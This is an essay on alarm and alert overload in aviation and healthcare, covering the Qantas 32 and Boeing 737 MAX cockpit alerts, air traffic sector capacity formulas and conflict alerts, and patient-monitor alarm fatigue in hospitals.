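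Combining alerts would not have helped much either, because designers can merge alerts only for failures they expect to occur together. The fragments of the turbine disc cut through wiring that designers had separated so that a single failure could not disable both a system and its backup. The damage was greater even than predicted by the model that regulators had provided for burst engines.

Several messages also made each other harder to believe. The engine had burst on the left, but ECAM reported trouble in a hydraulic system powered by the two engines on the right. The crew stopped to consider whether ECAM was faulty and checked the engine and hydraulic pages before deciding to follow the displayed procedures. These checks were sensible, but they added to the handling time when the list was longest. An advisory about low oil in the second engine also kept returning after the crew had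 shut that engine down.

Airbus told the investigators that every message reflected a real condition and was therefore valid. The captain, de Crespigny (2012), wrote in a reply to a reader in *QF32 Book* that many checklists were correct but many were not, because of failed sensors and faulty system logic. Both statements can be true to some extent, since a message may report a real fault while its procedure assumes that the rest of the aircraft is intact. For instance, the crew decided against further fuel transfers because they did not trust the damaged fuel system. De Crespigny's rule was never to act on a single indication, so he looked for other evidence of each fault before starting its checklist. Less of this checking would be needed if the faults were independent.

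The software for calculating landing distance failed in a similar way. It lengthened the estimated distance by a factor for each failed system and, at or below the aircraft's maximum landing weight, added a safety margin to each factor. When the pilots entered nine failed systems and the maximum landing weight, the software returned no result because the calculated distance exceeded the runway. They then entered the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher. Because this was above the maximum, the software applied the margin only once and calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare. The margin was reasonable for a single fault but became excessive when applied nine times. Airbus later corrected the software.

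In *Technical Lessons from QF32* (2015), the flight's captain, de Crespigny, suggested showing pilots how many checklists are pending, which he says the later Airbus A350 does. The count would help a crew decide whether to finish the checklists or land first, though it would not reduce the work. He also wanted repeated alarms toned down.

### What five pilots could do

Airbus designed the A380 to be flown by two pilots, but five were on the flight deck. A second officer was there to relieve the captain and first officer on the long flight. A check captain was assessing the captain, and a more senior check captain was supervising the assessor.

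The extra pilots could not divide the list among themselves. One pilot had to fly while another read and acted, and for some switches both had to agree on the right one before anyone touched it. The crew therefore had to work through the checklists one at a time, and having a third or fourth pilot work the controls would have increased the risk of two people operating the same system.

The additional pilots took on work that would otherwise have interrupted the list. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage and saw fuel streaming from the left wing. The supervising check captain and the captain shared the passenger announcements, and the additional pilots calculated the landing distance. The ATSB found that their presence did not interfere with the two pilots handling the emergency.

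Even so, cabin crew who saw the damage got no response when they tried to call the flight deck soon after the engine burst. The airline also sent a message saying it had received multiple failure reports from the aircraft, but the pilots only had time to acknowledge it.

According to Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016), de Crespigny believes that any Qantas crew would have been just as successful. He may be right, because the aircraft was controllable, the autopilot still worked, and the crew had enough fuel to circle while they worked through the list. A crew of two would probably have taken longer, because they would have had to break off for the landing calculation and cabin reports. The flight is good evidence that a skilled crew can clear a very long list with an hour to spare, but little evidence of how they would manage the same list with five minutes of fuel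 or an aircraft that is hard to control.

### The response Boeing assumed

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, leaving their pilots little time to respond. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both accidents began with false readings from a sensor that measures angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift.

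The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted during manual flight with the flaps retracted, when either of two angle-of-attack sensors read above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

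*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing assessed the hazard of MCAS moving the stabiliser when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls and would follow the procedures they had memorised. On this basis, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

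FAA guidance to manufacturers supported the assumption about timing. It stated that because the pilot would act immediately, the extra control forces would not last for any significant time. In the queueing model, this means a waiting time of zero, which is reasonable only if the pilot has nothing else to deal with.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the failures that could trigger MCAS, such as a false sensor reading, so the pilots did not have to deal with the other alerts that such a failure would cause.

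### What the crews faced

The same false reading affected several systems. It set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and caused the captain's airspeed and altitude to disagree with the first officer's. These effects also appeared on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with a different crew:

| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | Alerts | Response to MCAS |
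|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | About 20° | Stick shaker, airspeed disagreement, altitude disagreement | Countered several movements, then cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | The same | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | The same, with a general caution alert | Countered two movements and cut the power, which was apparently restored before the crash |

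The stick shaker was a false alarm triggered by a faulty reading. The two disagreement alerts were accurate but directed attention to procedures for unreliable instruments. The pilots needed the runaway stabiliser procedure to stop MCAS, and they had to recognise this from the turning trim wheel, the dropping nose and the force on the controls. The crew of the earlier flight carried out all three procedures.

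On Lion Air 610, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in the last six minutes. That is a rate of more than 33 times per ten minutes, higher than the highest alarm rate in the Louisiana experiments, at which trained operators fell behind. The comparison is loose because pressing a switch on the control wheel takes less time than diagnosing a refinery alarm. The crew kept up with most of the movements, but each correction removed only the immediate danger, and the repeated corrections left little uninterrupted time to work out why the nose kept dropping.

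The crew of the earlier flight had the same alerts and solved the problem, so at least one crew could handle the workload. But they solved it only after the stabiliser had moved several times, and the captain briefly restored the power before cutting it again. The NTSB noted that the pilots on all three flights responded differently from each other and from what Boeing had assumed. The safety assessment depended on an immediate response, so the successful flight also contradicts it.

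A more detailed procedure did not prevent the crash of Ethiopian Airlines 302. After the first accident, the FAA had required Boeing's flight manual to explain more fully what a false sensor reading would do and to tell pilots to leave the electric trim off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them. This stopped the stabiliser where it was, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

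The evidence that the alerts slowed the pilots is indirect. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports, and nobody had compared crews facing the same MCAS failure with and without the other alerts. Design, training and experience may also have affected how the pilots responded. MCAS relied on a single reading and could act repeatedly, which would have been dangerous even without the other alerts. But Boeing had no evidence that pilots would respond immediately while the column shook and their instruments disagreed, because it had not tested that.

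Assessing only average performance would also have been inadequate. Clint Balog, who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, said in the Daily Herald that some pilots stay focused under almost any number of warnings. If others lose track, a test with a few capable pilots can make a design look safer than it is. The FAA's alerting circular therefore asks for evaluations by pilots with varied backgrounds and expertise.

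### Testing the assumptions

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to reassess every 737 MAX hazard for which the company had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to unwanted movements of the controls, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany the failure. Where pilots might respond differently, the NTSB wanted Boeing to change the design, the procedures or the training. It asked for the same review of all other airliner types approved in the United States, and for the FAA to alert foreign regulators.

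Two recommendations were for the FAA to develop ways to test assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures, then write those methods into its rules and guidance. The remaining two were to set standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots the most important action when several alerts are present, then require such tools to be installed.

Such tools could have helped more in the 737 MAX accidents than on Qantas 32. On the A380, many systems had failed, whereas the main alerts in each 737 MAX accident came from one bad sensor reading that had spread through connected systems. A computer that compared the two sensors could in principle trace the alerts to that reading. It would still have to identify the faulty sensor or alert the pilots that it could not.

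By 2019, it was well known that multiple alerts could make a failure harder to diagnose. In 1996, an FAA team reported that the many secondary alerts after a major failure could hide the primary one, and called for better diagnostic tools. A joint FAA-industry study in 2002 found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators concluded that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blockage from the successive failure messages or connect the messages with the right procedure.

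In its 2010 circular, the FAA already told manufacturers to evaluate alerts in combination as well as individually. However, a test of the alerting system measures whether pilots can understand the alerts, while Boeing's hazard assessment examined whether they could control the aircraft. A manufacturer can pass both without finding out whether pilots can understand the alerts and control the aircraft at the same time.

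Designers cannot test every combination of alerts. An aircraft with 100 different alerts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Designers can reduce the task by starting from a physical event, such as a failed sensor or a burst disc, and working out which alerts it will cause. The NTSB has recommended roughly this approach. It works well for a false sensor reading, because the connections between systems are known, but it would have worked less well for Qantas 32, where the alerts depended on the path of each disc fragment.

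Section 25.1322 has not changed since these accidents. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, still showed the 2010 text in February 2026, and the FAA lists the 2010 circular as active. The NTSB's recommendations also covered safety assessments, which come under other rules, so the unchanged text is only partial evidence of what the FAA now requires.

### Alerts that pilots switch off

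Removing alerts can also cause deaths. Terrain warning systems warn pilots when they are flying towards the ground, and AIN's *FAA Warns about Muting TAWS Aural Alerts* (2023) reports that accidents in which a controllable jet hits the ground have declined significantly since operators began installing these systems in the 1970s. Many pilots who regularly fly below the height at which the alerts begin find them a nuisance and mute them.

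In 2015 a small sightseeing aircraft crashed into a mountain in Alaska in worsening weather, killing the pilot and all eight passengers. Plane & Pilot's *FAA Says Don't Mute TAWS Alerts* lists it among several accidents in which the terrain alerts were off. By flying with them off, the pilot gave up any chance of a warning, though it is uncertain whether one would have prevented the crash. In 2023 the FAA warned operators against muting the alerts.

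The Alaskan aircraft was not an airliner, and its work involved flying low. A warning designed for aircraft that approach the ground only to land will sound often on a sightseeing flight among mountains, when the pilot can usually see the terrain. Its predictive value is therefore low in clear weather. It is much higher when cloud hides the mountains, but that doesn't help a pilot who has already muted the alert. Ordering pilots to leave the alert on doesn't solve this, because they may learn to ignore it. Sorkin and Woods argue for setting an alarm to suit the person who uses it, which suggests different thresholds for low-level flying.

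An automatic inhibit is safer than a mute switch because it ends when the phase of flight changes. The FAA requires a clear indication for as long as pilots manually inhibit an alert. Pilots who clear a message while the fault remains should be able to recall the message. They also need a way to silence a false alert that interferes with flying, but designers must place the control where pilots won't operate it by accident or habit.

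Automatic inhibits depend on the aircraft detecting its phase of flight. After Qantas 32 landed, ECAM showed some messages it had withheld during the approach. It continued to withhold others because the final phase of flight could not begin while the No. 1 engine was running, and cut wiring prevented the crew from shutting that engine down. Firefighters needed about three hours to stop it with foam. A designer who had assumed that engines always stop soon after landing would have expected a delay of minutes. The passengers were off the aircraft by the time the engine stopped, and the investigators did not report any harm from the withheld messages.

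The same flight also shows why some alerts must reach the crew however many others are listed. During the final approach, a voice warned at 1,000 feet and again at 362 feet that the aircraft had too little energy. The captain added thrust both times. An earlier message had told the crew that they had lost the protections against flying too slowly, but only one had gone, and the remaining warnings were genuine. After nearly two hours of alerts, the captain could still recognise the voice warnings at once and act on them, because they had their own sound and called for a single response.

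## Air traffic controllers, sector limits and conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers have more protection from overload than pilots because the authorities limit traffic, whereas pilots have to deal with every fault on their aircraft, however many occur at once. Each controller, or pair of controllers, looks after a block of airspace called a sector. If a forecast shows more aircraft in a sector than its controllers can handle, staff can split the sector, reroute some flights or keep them on the ground. This requires a limit for each sector, which official methods calculate from the time that aircraft take up. These limits are useful for planning but predict workload only roughly, since ten aircraft on crossing paths need far more attention than ten in a line.

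Controllers also receive automatic alerts when two aircraft get too close together or one gets too close to the ground. Many of these alerts need no response, and the evidence on how this affects controllers is mixed.

### Thirty-six seconds per aircraft

In the United States, the FAA runs air traffic control as well as approving airliners. It gives each sector a Monitor Alert Parameter, the number of aircraft at which a computer notifies staff that the sector may be too busy. From 1995 to 2018, the FAA calculated this number from the average time that aircraft spent in the sector:

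aircraft in the sector at once = average flight time in seconds ÷ 36

If aircraft take eight minutes (480 seconds) to cross the sector, the limit is 480 ÷ 36, or 13. The table in the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) runs from 5 aircraft for a three-minute crossing to 18 for crossings of eleven minutes or more. Facilities could adjust the number by up to three either way, and by more if their traffic managers and the affected area's representatives agreed.

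The formula allows 36 seconds of the controller's time for each aircraft. This figure was derived from a traffic limit, not measured. According to ICAO's *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport Capacity and Airspace Capacity* (2026), a draft guide from the United Nations' aviation agency, the FAA assumed that sectors work best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes, and 900 seconds divided by 25 is 36. At that limit, a controller accepts a new aircraft every 36 seconds, and if each one stays for eight minutes, about 13 are present at once. If each aircraft actually took 36 seconds to handle, the controller would be busy 100% of the time, which would be reckless. But the figure may already include some reserve. If controllers at that rate were busy for 70% of the time, each aircraft would take about 25 seconds.

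The FAA also assumed that a sector should hold no more than 18 aircraft in any one minute, which is why the table's values stop at 18. For a 20-minute crossing, the formula alone would allow 33 aircraft. With 18, a new aircraft enters about every 67 seconds, and the 36-second tasks fill only about half the controller's time. The cap makes sense if people can keep track of only a limited number of aircraft at once, even when few of them need attention.

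Brazil starts from radio calls. Its formula is:

aircraft at once = availability × flight time ÷ (calls per aircraft × length of a call)

Availability is the share of the controller's time left for planning how to keep aircraft apart. According to ICAO, it is usually 40% where controllers have no radar or similar surveillance and 60% where they do. In ICAO's worked example, each aircraft takes twelve minutes (720 seconds) to cross the sector and needs six calls of nine seconds (54 seconds in total). With 60% availability, the limit is 0.6 × 720 ÷ 54, or 8 aircraft.

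The FAA's old table would have allowed 18 aircraft in a sector with the same crossing time. Differences in airspace and equipment could explain part of the gap, but Brazil's example also allows 90 seconds per aircraft once the availability factor is included, two and a half times the FAA's figure. Both countries then adjust the result for factors such as route layout and the demands of neighbouring sectors.

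### Full at 42 minutes in the hour

To estimate a sector's capacity, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, runs a day's traffic through a computer simulation. When an aircraft enters the sector, changes height or comes into conflict with another, the program assigns the controller a task with a fixed length in seconds. Adding up these times gives the controller's working time in each hour. The sector reaches its capacity when one controller's tasks fill 70% of the hour, or 42 minutes. Russo explains in *Determining Sector Capacity* that the other 30% is for work that no single event triggers, such as general monitoring of the radar screen.

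The full simulation takes a long time to prepare, because experts have to agree on the tasks and their lengths. Flynn, Benkouar and Christien (2003), in *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation*, used a shorter formula:

seconds of work = 43 × flights + 70 × crossing conflicts + 10 × other conflicts + 15 × climbs and descents

A crossing conflict involves two aircraft whose paths intersect. The other conflicts involve aircraft on the same track, either following each other or approaching head-on.

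Suppose half the flights in a sector climb or descend, and there are five crossing conflicts and four others in an hour. The conflicts take 390 seconds, and each flight takes 50.5 seconds on average. Within 70% of the hour, or 2,520 seconds, there is time for the conflicts and 42 flights. Seven more crossing conflicts would reduce the limit to 32 flights, a drop of almost a quarter.

Conflicts also tend to increase faster than traffic. Forty aircraft make 780 possible pairs and 44 make 946, so 10% more aircraft create about 21% more pairs that could conflict.

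The FAA now adds up task times too. In 2018 it replaced the flight-time table with a workload model. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) explains that the old method did not account for the workload and complexity of particular sectors or for changes over time, and did not cover the combinations of sectors that facilities often use. According to ICAO, the new model sets its threshold at 90% of the time available.

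| Method | Work counted | Share of time treated as full |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, 1995 to 2018 | A flat 36 seconds per aircraft | 100% |
| Brazil | Radio calls | 40% to 60% |
| EUROCONTROL | Timed tasks triggered by events | 70% |
| FAA, since 2018 | Timed tasks, including scanning | 90% |

A utilisation threshold is hard to interpret without the list of tasks it covers. The FAA's 90% threshold includes time spent scanning the screen, which EUROCONTROL leaves in the 30% above its own 70% threshold. A controller who spends 20% of the time scanning and 70% on other tasks would therefore be at the limit under both methods. The American threshold would look much riskier if both covered the same tasks, because in the simple queueing model a task takes on average ten times its handling time to complete at 90% utilisation and about three times at 70%.

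### When the forecast is too high

The FAA's computers predict how many aircraft each sector will hold, using flight plans or, if an airline hasn't filed one yet, past flights. Time periods well below the limit appear in green, those near it in yellow and those above it in red. The 2014 order recommended looking one and a half to two and a half hours ahead and acting about an hour before the busy period. Staff were to act mainly when the predicted number stayed at or above the limit for a sustained period, usually more than five minutes.

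The limit triggers a review but does not automatically stop aircraft from entering the sector. *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, by Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, describes the usual responses. Staff may accept a short peak, split the sector between two controllers or assign an additional controller to it. If that isn't enough, they can ask for more space between aircraft, hold flights in the air, reroute them or delay them on the ground.

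Suppose a sector can accept 42 flights an hour and airlines plan 50 for the hour from five o'clock. Eight flights must wait or take another route. If all eight wait and another 38 are planned for the hour from six, four of the eight fit in then and the other four wait until seven. A backlog of unanswered alarms in a refinery follows the same arithmetic. The delayed flights wait at departure gates, though, which costs money and annoys passengers but doesn't add to the controller's work.

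This makes air traffic control a good fit for the queueing models in which a rule holds back tasks until the person has recovered. Holding back flights is also expensive. Flynn and colleagues estimate that air traffic delays cost airlines between €1.3 billion and €1.9 billion a year. Airlines therefore have a reason to press for higher limits, whereas a refinery loses nothing by sending its operators fewer useless alarms.

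Splitting a sector between two controllers less than doubles its capacity, because they have to coordinate every aircraft that passes between them and each aircraft spends less time in the smaller sectors. Under the old formula, cutting an eight-minute sector into two four-minute sectors gave each a limit of 7 aircraft, or 14 in total, compared with 13 for the original sector. The gain was this small because the formula assumed that each aircraft took the full 36 seconds of a controller's time in each half. A controller may need less time for an aircraft that stays only four minutes, so the true gain is probably larger.

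An hourly limit can also allow a short rush, since 42 flights might all enter within 20 minutes. Senger, a controller at EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht, writes that the centre uses four values for each sector, including the entries in an hour and the entries in any 20 minutes. ICAO distinguishes the number of aircraft entering a sector from the number inside it at one time.

### What a count of aircraft misses

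Flynn and colleagues tested their methods on 14 sectors at Maastricht, using the traffic of 4 July 2001. In one sector, hours with a workload of 50% to 55% had anywhere from 29 to 51 flights. A limit of 40 flights an hour would have turned away traffic that the controllers could have handled easily, and an hour with 39 difficult flights might still have overloaded them.

The same problem affected the American formula. Hanson and colleagues accept its logic but criticise the use of 36 seconds everywhere. The formula may allow too many aircraft where two streams of traffic merge, because they need more attention there, and too few where all aircraft fly level in the same direction. They attribute the simplification to a lack of data, since radar records show how long an aircraft stays in a sector but not how long the controller spends on it.

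Even the method of averaging flight times could change a sector's calculated limit. Hanson and colleagues examined 779,095 flights through 42 sectors run from Miami. For one week, they compared each hour's average flight time with the average for the whole day, from seven to seven. In one sector the two differed by as much as 7.6 minutes, enough to change the calculated limit by almost 13 aircraft, although the cap of 18 would have reduced that change. The official method also did not specify whether to count aircraft that only clipped the corner of a sector. Leaving out flights of less than a minute raised the limit by one aircraft on average and by more than three in the most affected sector.

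The FAA's newer method accounts for complexity by sorting traffic into types. In ICAO's example, these range from level cruising with little risk of conflict to delays combined with climbs, descents and a high risk of conflict. Each type has an alert value based on the highest traffic count observed for it. The values run from 17 to 22 aircraft, and weighting them by how often each type occurs gives a sector limit of 20.

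This is an improvement, but using the highest observed count is risky because it shows only that controllers once handled that much traffic, not that they could also have handled a surprise. Averaging causes a smaller problem, since a limit of 20 is three aircraft too high for the two types with a value of 17, which make up about 2% of the time. The FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* allows staff to lower the limit for storms, turbulence or broken equipment. Hanson and colleagues had heard that under the old system people often adjusted their own threshold without entering the change in the computer, so the colours on the screen would have stayed the same.

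Flynn and colleagues preferred to base the limit on the harder hours. The standard method plotted workload against the number of flights and drew a curve through the middle of the points. Their first method discarded every point below that curve and fitted a new curve to the rest. Their second kept only the lowest traffic counts that produced each level of workload. They averaged the two results because the second method can depend on a few very rare situations.

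These changes brought the estimates closer to the capacities that the air traffic services had declared. Across the twelve sectors with a declared capacity, the standard curve exceeded it by about five flights an hour on average, while the averaged pessimistic methods exceeded it by one or two. The improvement was uneven. For one sector with a declared capacity of 33, the pessimistic average was still 44.

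None of these figures measures controllers' actual workload. The services declared the capacities themselves, and the simulations add up assumed task times. ICAO warns that such simulations lack a controller's judgement and experience, and recommends that working controllers help correct them. Tests with controllers in a realistic simulator come closer to the real work but cost more. On this evidence, counting tasks is clearly better than counting aircraft, but neither method can reliably predict the hour in which a controller will fall behind.

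### Alerts that need no response

Limits on traffic reduce conflicts but can't prevent all of them, so controllers also have automatic alerts. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) lists the conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft may come too close, and the minimum safe altitude warning, which warns that an aircraft is too low.

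Researchers at the FAA estimated how many of these alerts are nuisance alerts from how long they lasted, how often controllers responded and when. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, give these shares:

| Type of control | Conflict alerts | Low-altitude warnings |
|---|---|---|
| En route, between airports | 62% | 91% |
| Terminal, around airports | 44% | 61% |

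The estimates depend partly on whether controllers responded, so an important alert that a controller overlooked could count as a nuisance. But 91% of en route low-altitude warnings were counted as nuisances, so a few such errors would barely change the result.

Conflict alerts can be far less reliable than the American figures suggest. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers eleven months of alerts from a system for upper airspace in West Africa. Experts judged 313 of the 315 conflict alerts to be false, which leaves about one true alert every five or six months. The system produced less than one conflict alert a day, so a limit on the alarm rate would not have revealed the problem.

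### Guam, 1997

Frequent nuisance alerts can lead an organisation to switch off the alert system. Early on 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard.

The FAA had restricted the island's low-altitude warning system because of nuisance alerts. The system no longer gave warnings within 54 nautical miles of the radar, an area that included the hill and the whole approach to the runway. It worked only in a one-mile-wide ring around that area, over the sea.

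Investigators later ran a simulation and found that the unrestricted system would have raised an alert about a minute before the crash. A controller would still have had to notice it and reach the crew by radio in time. The NTSB mainly blamed how the crew flew the approach, and named the FAA's deliberate restriction of the system as a contributing factor.

The restriction eliminated nuisance alerts but also removed nearly all of the protection. The FAA could have withheld alerts only where ordinary flights kept triggering them, as a refinery withholds certain alarms in particular operating modes. This takes more work, because someone has to find out where the nuisance alerts come from and then check that the remaining coverage includes the dangerous terrain. Either approach could have met a target that only called for fewer alerts.

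### A search for the cry-wolf effect

Laboratory experiments have found that people respond less to alarms that are often false. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the same effect among working controllers. They used radar records of the traffic around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they established whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course or altitude in response, how long this took and whether the aircraft ended up closer than the rules allow.

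Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation. This suggests that false alerts did not teach controllers to ignore the system. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

That last finding probably explains the others. Controllers watch the traffic anyway and can check an alert on their screens. This ability to check also weakened the effect in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues. A controller who has already seen a conflict and turned one of the aircraft doesn't depend on the alert, so past false alarms matter less. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), an article from the same group, notes that false alarms do cause the effect in health care and in the monitoring of other systems.

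The study has the advantage of real controllers handling real traffic. Its main weakness is that it compares only five facilities, which may also have differed in traffic, training and equipment. About 263 of the alerts were true, an average of about 53 per facility. If controllers normally missed one true alert in twenty, they would have missed about 13 in the whole sample, too few to detect anything but a large difference between facilities.

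Radar records also don't show what a controller was thinking. A controller who had stopped paying attention to alerts but still spotted every conflict would look the same in them as one who relied on the alerts. The difference would show only when the controller missed a conflict and the alert was the last protection, which is rare.

The result also does not apply to all alerts. More than half of the alerts in the sample were true, a much higher share than for en route low-altitude warnings. The study could not have detected what happened at Guam, because it measured responses to alerts and staff there had switched the alert off. Its findings are a good reason not to assume that controllers ignore conflict alerts, but they do little to justify a system in which nine out of ten alerts need no response.

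### One controller and two positions at Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an arriving airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists controller workload and the combining of control positions among the safety issues. According to AVweb's *NTSB DCA midair collision was preventable*, the board cited both in its finding on the cause, along with the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft.

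The tower had one position for aeroplanes landing and taking off and another for helicopters. That evening one controller worked both. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, sets out the report's analysis of his workload:

| Time before the collision | Situation |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes onwards | He handles between 7 and 12 aircraft |
| 10 to 15 minutes | Traffic peaks at 10 aircraft, and he feels "a little overwhelmed" |
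| 7½ minutes | One helicopter leaves |
| 90 seconds | He has 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters |
| 20 seconds | He asks the helicopter crew whether they can see the airliner |

In the last two minutes before the collision, the controller and the pilots on his frequencies made 29 transmissions, about one every four seconds. Some pilots transmitted at the same time, so the crew of one inbound airliner had to call three times. The controller had meant to tell the crew of another airliner about the helicopter they were about to collide with, but he did not get back to them because of other tasks.

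The controller said he would have asked for a second person if two more helicopters had come. He had earlier considered asking but decided against it when a helicopter left. Traffic then rose to twelve aircraft within minutes, and the NTSB thought he probably felt overwhelmed again. The tower's procedures gave controllers no specific guidance on workload or when to ask for relief.

The operations supervisor was supposed to monitor the controller's workload and could separate the positions at any time. The NTSB found that enough staff were present to do so. He told investigators that there had been no need in the previous hour because the controller had only one helicopter at a time, but there had been up to five. The supervisor had been working for more than four hours, over two of them in that role, and the NTSB concluded that he was probably less alert as a result. Rules on breaks covered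 controllers but not supervisors.

Investigators could not establish why the positions were combined earlier in the day, because in June 2024 the tower had dropped its requirement to record the reason. There can be good reasons to combine them. Some controllers said that one person handling both had a better overall picture and less coordination to do. Others valued the second controller watching the traffic and the less crowded frequency that came with separate positions. If the positions had been separate, one controller would have had seven aeroplanes in the last 90 seconds and another five helicopters.

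The NTSB concluded that the traffic was heavy and complex enough to require separate positions, and that combining them had increased the controller's workload and reduced his awareness of the situation. It said only that with separate positions the helicopter crew "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory". It recommended limits on how long supervisors work without relief and a tool to help them assess risk.

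En-route staff act on a forecast about an hour ahead, but this tower relied on two people noticing the overload as it happened. A controller who is falling behind has little attention left for judging his own workload, and handing over half the traffic takes time he may not have. A few more helicopters, which could arrive within a couple of minutes, were enough to take him from a comfortable load to his limit.

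A recording captured the conflict alert sounding in the tower, and less than two seconds later the controller asked the helicopter crew if they could see the airliner. He remembered noticing the conflict during his own scan, so the alert may not have prompted the question. Either way, he did not ignore the danger, which fits what Wickens and colleagues found. The supervisor did not remember the alert. The assistant controller, whose duties included watching for conflicts, heard it while writing down helicopter movements.

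The controller then told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner and approved their request to keep clear by sight. According to the NTSB, he should have given both crews a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as a turn or a climb. Asking a question took less thought than working out such an instruction. The conflict alert came when he was least able to respond fully, because he was already busy and about 20 seconds remained.

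Conflict alerts were common at the airport discussed in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026). Wilson calls desensitisation a concern but does not conclude that it affected anyone on the night of the collision. She also reports that the alert looked and sounded the same regardless of the conflict's severity, and that clearer signs of severity would reduce mental effort and speed up the response. The NTSB made two recommendations to the FAA about the alert system.

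The FAA requires flight-deck alerts to show urgency. For air traffic control systems, a report that the FAA sponsored in 2019 and 2020 found that the agency had a few standards for alerts but no guide on how to design them or combine them with other equipment.

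## Patient monitors in hospitals

Hospitals have no accepted limit on how many alarms one nurse should receive, and usually nobody has authority over the total. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm when a reading goes outside its limits or the heartbeat changes. Most of these alarms need no response. Nurses can take several minutes to check on the patient, perhaps because they are busy or have learned to expect nothing wrong, and these two causes call for different remedies.

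*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death that brought alarm fatigue to public attention in 2010. The patient's monitor raised several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Staff with alarm fatigue have become less sensitive to alarms after hearing too many, but a nurse might also not recall an alarm because they were busy elsewhere.

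### How the alarms add up

Several machines around one bed send alarms to the same nurse. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms during 40 hours in a coronary care unit. Patient monitors produced 227 of them, and the rest came from infusion pumps, ventilators and other equipment. If the maker of the monitors had halved the number of alarms they produced, the total would have fallen by only 27%.

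According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers deliberately give their alarms low specificity, accepting many false alarms. This makes sense for each device, because investigators can trace a missed cardiac arrest to the monitor that failed to detect it, but no single device is responsible when a nurse receives more alarms than anyone could answer.

Some alarms remain on monitors even though doctors have abandoned the treatment that justified them. In the late 1960s hospitals began giving drugs to patients with frequent extra heartbeats, so manufacturers built alarms to detect the beats. A trial published in 1989 found that the drugs increased deaths compared with a placebo, and extra beats were no longer a reason for treatment. The monitors that Drew and colleagues studied still produced 854,901 alarms for extra beats in March 2013, though the hospital had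 set these alarms to be silent. The alarms are still useful only as an early sign of danger in patients taking certain drugs.

It is also easier to start monitoring a patient than to stop. For *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 staff at three Swedish emergency departments, where alarms averaged 10 to 18 per nurse per hour. One doctor described taking a patient off a monitor as the more active decision. Nobody was assigned to watch the central screens. Almost everyone interviewed thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, and another doctor said that colleagues may leave an alarm sounding because they think it is somebody else's problem.

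### A month in five intensive-care units

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in the five adult intensive-care units of the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. There were 381,560 audible alarms, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed.

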